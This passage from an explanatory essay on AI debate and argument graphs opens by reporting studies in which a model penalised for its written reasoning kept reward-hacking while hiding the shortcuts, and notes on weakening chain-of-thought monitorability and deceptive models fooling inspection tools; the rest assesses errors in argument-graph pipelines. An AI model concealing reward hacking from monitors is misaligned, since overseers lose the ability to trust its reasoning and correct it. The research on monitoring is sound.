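- Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in what the model wrote.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, disclosed shortcuts fell by about a tenth and undisclosed ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was behaving better. In a comparable run without access to the model's thoughts, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline.

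Debate training deliberately applies pressure of this kind, since the judge rewards debaters for what they write. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* separates rewards that conflict with readable reasoning from those that are aligned with it or unrelated to it. In one test, a model tracking coin flips under a conflicting penalty for length began to use abbreviations that made its reasoning unclear. A debater defending a false answer faces a similar conflict, because it would lose the debate if it gave its reasons openly.

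Written reasoning can still be good evidence of what a model is doing. *CoT Monitoring* (CoT means chain of thought) reports that GPT-4o could detect reward hacking by a stronger model, o3-mini, by reading its reasoning during programming tasks. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. But both papers are describing reasoning that a model writes while it works, rather than speeches it writes to persuade a judge.

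Even this evidence depends on how developers train the model. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8% of episodes, and this was at least the second such incident. Redwood Research says this significantly reduces confidence that the reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that the company's ability to rely on monitoring models' reasoning is "progressively diminishing". The commentary also says that GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor at working without written reasoning and at controlling what it writes there.

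### Letting debaters inspect each other

A model's words may not reveal its reasons, but an opponent could look for them inside the model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a form of debate in which two copies of one model argue before a human judge. Each can question earlier versions of the other, as in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates. Each can also examine the other's internals with interpretability tools, and can win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or otherwise dangerous thinking.

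Suppose Bob tells the judge that the crane is too heavy. Alice could examine the version of Bob that wrote the sentence and look for signs that he expected it to mislead. If she found some, outsiders with access to the same model and tools could repeat the measurement. They would still have to agree on what the result meant, and a pattern associated with deception in one setting might mean something else in another.

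Hubinger doubts that the method would be easy to train. The debaters would have to learn how to inspect a model, what to look for, and that inspection can win debates. Examples of caught deception would require deceptive models, which developers are trying not to create. The game also requires some deception, because Bob, the second debater, has to defend an answer it considers less likely. A tool that detected every insincere argument would therefore flag Bob for following the rules. The rules would need to distinguish this deception from deception that serves a hidden aim beyond the debate, and Hubinger is unsure what condition could do so. He also warns elsewhere in the overview that a deceptive model might try to fool the inspection tools.

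No published experiment appears to have tested this proposal. Recent debate experiments still rely on text. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, told their judge that no one had access to tools such as code execution, search or a calculator.

The closest work may be *Latent Debate* (2025), which builds an argument graph from signals inside a single model. Its "arguments" are internal components that carry the model's judgment of a claim, and a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework represents how the model weighs them. Unlike graphs made of sentences, this graph takes its nodes from the process that produced the answer. But the graph is a surrogate, a simpler stand-in for the model, and it explains the model only to the extent that the two work alike. The method also has no opponent who could use the signals to expose a lie.

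## What in an argument graph remains unchecked?

A reader can accept an argument graph as a justification without knowing what went on inside the model, but must still decide whether to believe the graph's contents. Repeating the calculation doesn't help, because a language model usually supplied the statements, links and scores it starts from. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) criticize ArgLLMs for computing verdicts from base scores and link labels that "are never checked".

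Cakar and Kristensson's system shows where errors can enter. It builds its graph from ordinary prose, as anyone turning a debate transcript into a graph would have to.

### From a report to a graph

Cakar and Kristensson first have a panel of AI agents, typically five to eight, write a risk assessment. A coordinator leads them through the Structured What-If Technique, a method that industry uses to identify risks systematically. Each expert combines an agent that proposes ideas, one that criticises them and one that writes up the result. The system then turns the finished document into a graph:

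1. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini picks out the statements that make or support a claim.
2. A much smaller model, ModernBERT, reads pairs of statements and decides whether the first supports the second, attacks it or does neither.
3. Software assembles the results into a bipolar assumption-based argumentation framework, in which every statement is an assumption that stands unless something defeats it.
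4. The user can add a file of known facts. These become fact nodes, which can attack the report's statements but which no statement can attack.

The framework has no base scores, so a statement is either in an acceptable set or out of it. As in Dung's graphs, a solver searches for large conflict-free sets that defend all their members. A set that contains a statement must also contain whatever that statement supports. If "each axle is under its limit" supports "the crane can cross", no acceptable set can contain the first without the second. A successful attack on one statement can therefore rule out every statement that supports it, directly or through other statements. Cakar and Kristensson found this a practical problem in risk assessments, which consist mostly of supporting links.

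### Errors in extracting statements

Cakar and Kristensson tested extraction on student essays. Their best model, GPT-4.1, scored 94.44 out of 100 on token-level F1, which measures how accurately words are marked as the start, middle or end of a statement, or as outside one. It scored 86.97 when only statements with exactly the right boundaries counted. The cheaper model in the working system did almost as well, with 94.08 and 86.21.

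Many boundary errors are harmless, but some change the meaning. Suppose the report contains the sentence "The crane can cross if the crew removes the counterweight first." An extractor that stops after "cross" omits the condition that makes the advice safe. In a long report, the few missing words would hardly affect the token-level score.

An extractor can also split one argument into several. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that simulates people changing their minds. Given 100 texts that each contained one argument, its extractor split 20 into several claims and found nothing in three. Under DF-QuAD, splitting a supporter with a strength of 0.6 into two supporters of that strength raises the combined support to 0.84, although nobody has offered a new reason. Yang and colleagues' system reduces this risk by setting aside the weaker of two similar claims.

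Mistakes in extracting statements also cause mistakes in the links between them. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that builds whole graphs from text. On biomedical abstracts, the system scored 51.5 out of 100 for finding links when given the correct statements, but 20.8 when it had to find the statements itself. On student essays, the scores were 22.9 and 0.4. The scoring exaggerates the problem, because a statement counted as wrong if its boundaries differed at all from the reference, and its links then counted as wrong too. People who graded the system's graphs of 42 short textbook arguments gave them average ratings of at least 2.85 out of 3.

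Pirozelli and colleagues also noticed that their system produced considerably different graphs from the same text on different runs. Two outsiders who start from the same transcript may therefore reach different verdicts, even if they both apply the same formula correctly.

### Errors in labelling links

GPT-4.1 labelled 81.6% of 434 test pairs correctly in Cakar and Kristensson's experiments, with a macro-F1 of 0.81. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of statements, so to save money the working system used ModernBERT, which was right about 80% of the time.

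A conclusion often depends on several links in a row. If each link has an 81.6% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all five links in a chain are right is

$$0.816^5\approx 0.36.$$

In practice, errors probably cluster in difficult passages, which would leave more chains entirely correct than if they were spread evenly. A wrong label also doesn't always change the verdict. But accuracy can be high for single links and still be low for whole chains.

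When ModernBERT labelled a link as an attack, it was right 89% of the time, but it found only 70% of the attacks in the test. Missed attacks are particularly serious because the framework accepts any unattacked statement by default.

The test also contained far fewer unrelated pairs than a real report would. Suppose a report has 100 statements and 200 real links. Comparing every statement with every other in both directions gives 9,900 pairs, of which 9,700 are unrelated. ModernBERT wrongly linked about 19% of the unrelated pairs in the test. At that rate, it would add about 1,800 false links to the roughly 160 real ones it would find. The actual number of false links is probably lower, since statements from distant parts of a report are easier to recognise as unrelated than statements from the same short text. The system can also reduce the number by comparing only statements in nearby sections.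 Even so, the test score doesn't measure what share of the links in a finished graph are real.

Performance on one collection of texts may not carry over to another. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, trained four small language models to recognise argumentative sentences in one dataset and tested them on others. The models' scores averaged 0.79 on the dataset they had trained on, and 97% of their scores on other datasets were lower. The researchers then deleted punctuation and function words such as "because" and "therefore". Three of the four models still did almost as well on the other datasets, which suggests that they had learned to recognise topics more than arguments.

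Cakar and Kristensson cite this study as a reason to use a large model for extraction, but their link classifier is more like the models that did badly. They acknowledge that the classifier may have learned peculiarities of its training data and call it the most important part of the system to improve.

Some objections don't fit the available labels. In an example from Pirozelli and colleagues, someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. The reply that a sprinkler ran overnight accepts that the lawn is wet and doesn't deny that it rained. It attacks the step from one to the other, and philosophers call this kind of attack an undercut. Their system can attach an attack to that step, but a graph that only links statements to statements has to show the reply as an attack on "the lawn is wet" or "it rained", neither of which the speaker meant to dispute.

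### What the fact check established

In the demonstration, the risk assessment's graph had one attack for every 12 supporting links, although the agents had instructions to challenge one another. To check whether the classifier was overlooking attacks, Cakar and Kristensson ran it on the first 2008 presidential debate between Barack Obama and John McCain, where it found one attack for every four supporting links. This shows that the classifier's results vary with the kind of document, but a plausible ratio doesn't establish that individual links are correct.

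Cakar and Kristensson then tested the fact nodes. They picked statements from the report by hand, wrote facts that contradicted them and added those facts to the graph. The system identified the contradictions. They had withheld the facts from the agents to create more conflicts for the demonstration. In real use, the user would supply the facts at the outset, when the agents could take them into account. Cakar and Kristensson give no rate of missed contradictions or false alarms.

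An engineer who had weighed the crane could add the fact that it weighs 45 tonnes with its counterweight. If the classifier recognised the conflict, that fact would defeat the statement that the crane weighs 30 tonnes. But an engineer who trusted the crane's papers would not have that fact to add, and the false statement would remain undefeated. A mistaken fact would also defeat a true statement, because nothing in the graph can attack a fact.

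After a fact check, the system can return the attacked statements to the agents, which then revise the report. Cakar and Kristensson include a sample response in which the coordinator requests an addendum from an expert. They did not test whether revision made the report more accurate, or whether any report's conclusions were true. Their scores measure how closely the models matched human annotations of statements and links, so a model could score perfectly on an argument with a false premise.

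### Where base scores come from

Cakar and Kristensson's framework has no base scores, so it treats a weak objection like a strong one. Systems that use base scores usually get them from a model. Freedman and colleagues combine accuracy and relevance in one score, so a reader can't tell whether the 0.85 given to the supporting argument about Kepler reflects confidence that his works were controversial or that controversy makes a ban likely.

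Jin and colleagues separate some of these questions in ARGORA. A model rates each argument for relevance, evidence and logic, and the base score is the average of the three ratings. But an argument rated 0.9 for relevance, 0.9 for logic and 0.1 for evidence still gets 0.63. Jin and colleagues also prompt the model to treat 0.5 as the normal score for an adequate argument and to expect most scores to fall between 0.30 and 0.70. An ARGORA score of 0.7 is therefore at the top of the expected range and doesn't mean the same as 0.7 from an ArgLLM.

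Small differences can decide a verdict. If another model gave the Kepler supporter 0.60 instead of 0.85 and left the attacker at 0.70, the claim would end at

$$0.5-0.5\times(0.70-0.60)=0.45,$$

and the verdict would change from "true" to "false". Any score of 0.70 or less for the supporter would have this effect.

*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) describes a system in which the agent that writes an argument also scores it. The paper calls the resulting strengths "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". If the scores were calibrated, about 85% of the arguments scored 0.85 would be sound.

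Yang and colleagues compared language-model scores with crowdsourced ratings of argument quality. The correlation was 0.089, close to zero. A small model trained on ratings of the same kind reached 0.720. That training gave it an advantage, but its higher correlation suggests that the crowd's ratings contain a pattern not reflected in the language-model scores.

Human ratings are an unreliable standard. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people asked which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time. A language model agreed with the majority 72% of the time. People can also find a false argument persuasive, so a model that always agreed with the majority could still give it a high score.

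For this reason, Freedman and colleagues tested scores indirectly, by checking whether they led to correct verdicts. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* took the same approach with three fairly small models. It compared asking a model directly for a score with three more elaborate methods, such as generating ten responses and measuring how much they differ. Asking directly was the most accurate method in 25 of 36 set-ups and was never significantly worse than the best. In one set-up with Gemma 2, it gave correct verdicts 65.6% of the time, compared with 46.4% to 52.6% for the other methods.

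This is evidence that models' scores contain some information about truth. But a quarter of the set-ups had one argument on each side and a neutral claim. Accuracy in those set-ups depended only on which argument scored higher, so it doesn't test whether 0.85 is a better score than 0.75. A second measure took the size of the final strengths into account, and asking directly came first on it in only 18 of the 36 set-ups. The researchers ran each set-up once.

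### Arguments that are missing

A reader who inspects every statement in a graph still can't tell which arguments are missing. Suppose someone adds a second objection to the claim about Kepler, with a score of 0.6. The combined attack rises to 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.88, which outweighs the supporter's 0.85, and the claim's score falls to 0.485. Even an objection with a score of 0.5 would prevent the verdict "true". The standard ArgLLM generates only one argument on each side, so it would not have generated this second objection.

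People also leave premises unstated because they seem obvious. One example from Pirozelli and colleagues is the argument that a teacher will have to pass every student because the college's board doesn't want to lose tuition fees. The argument works only if the teacher has to do what the board wants. Their system uses a model to supply such premises. Adding them to the graph gives an opponent something definite to attack, but the original speaker may not accept them.

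*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) has a person settle such questions. An expert states a position, and a model looks for commitments that conflict. The expert can withdraw a commitment, reword it or reject the claimed conflict. Only conflicts that the expert accepts enter the final knowledge base, and the transcript records how each one was added. A false alarm wastes one turn of the conversation. Allen considers missed conflicts the greater concern, since they give the expert nothing to accept or reject.

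### Which errors software can catch

Some mistakes in a graph don't require anyone's judgment. Bąba and Chudziak propose arranging checks in layers, so that cheap and exact ones come first and a graph reaches the next layer only after passing the one before:

| Layer | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Exact software checks | Required fields, unique labels, links to statements that exist, no circular support, no disconnected statements, wording that appears in the source |
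| Solver | Whether formal rules can evaluate the graph, and whether its main claim survives the attacks |
| Review by a model | Whether the reasoning makes sense and the graph matches the text |
| Debate between models | Questions on which the system is uncertain |
| People | Whatever debate does not settle |

The solver would block a graph that it couldn't evaluate. If the main claim lost or remained undecided, the solver would flag the graph but not block it, because an accurate graph of a bad argument should produce that result. Bąba and Chudziak limit debate to uncertain cases because they found in earlier work that debate without this limit raised doubts about good answers and didn't improve accuracy.

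The experiment compared exact checks with a model reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The researchers took human-drawn argument graphs of 112 short texts and converted them into a standard format. Each graph had three to ten nodes. They then made damaged copies, each with one structural defect, and showed every graph to the reviewer three times.

| Defect | Damaged graphs | Found in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
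| Missing field | 111 | 93% |
| Duplicate label | 111 | 100% |
| Link to a statement that doesn't exist | 112 | 100% |
| Circular support | 70 | 97% |

The reviewer was good at finding defects, but it also objected to the structure of 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs. On 6.2% of these graphs, it gave different verdicts to identical requests. Some objections arose because it confused an exception, which blocks an argument, with a premise, which supports it. A system that sends rejected graphs back for revision would needlessly return about one undamaged graph in ten.

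The software found every defect, raised no false objections and always gave the same answer. It took about one millisecond per graph, compared with 2,758 milliseconds for the reviewer. Its perfect score follows from the design of the test, which included only defects that the software could identify. Its speed and consistency are still good reasons to look for duplicate labels with software rather than a language model.

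In a further test, the same model generated graphs of the 112 texts. Wherever the format listed the permitted values for a field, the model used one of them. But the format allowed free text for the type of reasoning, and in 24 of the graphs the model entered something that wasn't a recognised type. The software had no list to check these entries against, and the reviewer would have had no criterion for judging them. A developer could fix this by adding a list of permitted types.

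Bąba and Chudziak tested the model reviewer on structural defects, which their proposal assigns to software, but not on whether a graph matches its text. None of the planted defects was a false premise, an attack mislabelled as support, or a missing objection. Bąba and Chudziak also did not test the solver layer, debate, human review, or the whole arrangement.

The crane's false weight could pass every layer because the sentence appears in the source, the graph has no loops and the main claim survives. A reviewer who compared the graph with the text would find a match. If the system were confident, there would be no debate, and no person would see the graph.

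### Do people find the errors?

Even a faulty graph has an advantage over an unexplained verdict, because a reader can point to the fault. Suppose a graph links "heavy cranes have crossed this bridge for thirty years" to "this crane can cross" as support. An engineer can reject that link and show others exactly what she changed.

This is an improvement if someone notices the error. Freedman et al. and Yin et al. both left studies with human users to future work, so their guarantees about contesting a graph don't show whether people would correct mistakes or introduce new ones.

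*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It tested whether people judge an AI's reasoning better when they see it as a graph. The 204 participants each answered 15 questions, read an AI's reasoning and could then change their answers. The reasoning led to a wrong answer in five cases. Some participants saw a graph of supporting and opposing statements, while others read the same content as organised text.

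On verbal logic puzzles, people who had the graph followed the AI to a wrong answer 14 percentage points less often and replaced its wrong answer with the right one 13 points more often. The benefit came from the hard questions, where the differences were 20 and 18 points, and was concentrated among people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking.

On visual puzzles about patterns of shapes, the graph led people to correct the AI's mistakes less often (by 23 points) and to reject correct reasoning more often (by 19 points). Wang and colleagues suggest that a graph of statements helps when the problem consists of statements, but gives people too little help checking what they see in a picture.

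Participants' opinions were a poor guide to these results. They were less satisfied with the graph on verbal puzzles, where it helped, and more satisfied with it on visual puzzles, where it didn't, so a developer who chose a format based on user satisfaction would have chosen wrongly for both.

The verbal result is encouraging for argument graphs, since most debates are verbal. But the participants were checking one model's reasoning, with no opposing debaters, base scores or calculated verdict. The puzzles also contained everything needed to solve them, so nobody had to notice that something like the crane's counterweight was missing.
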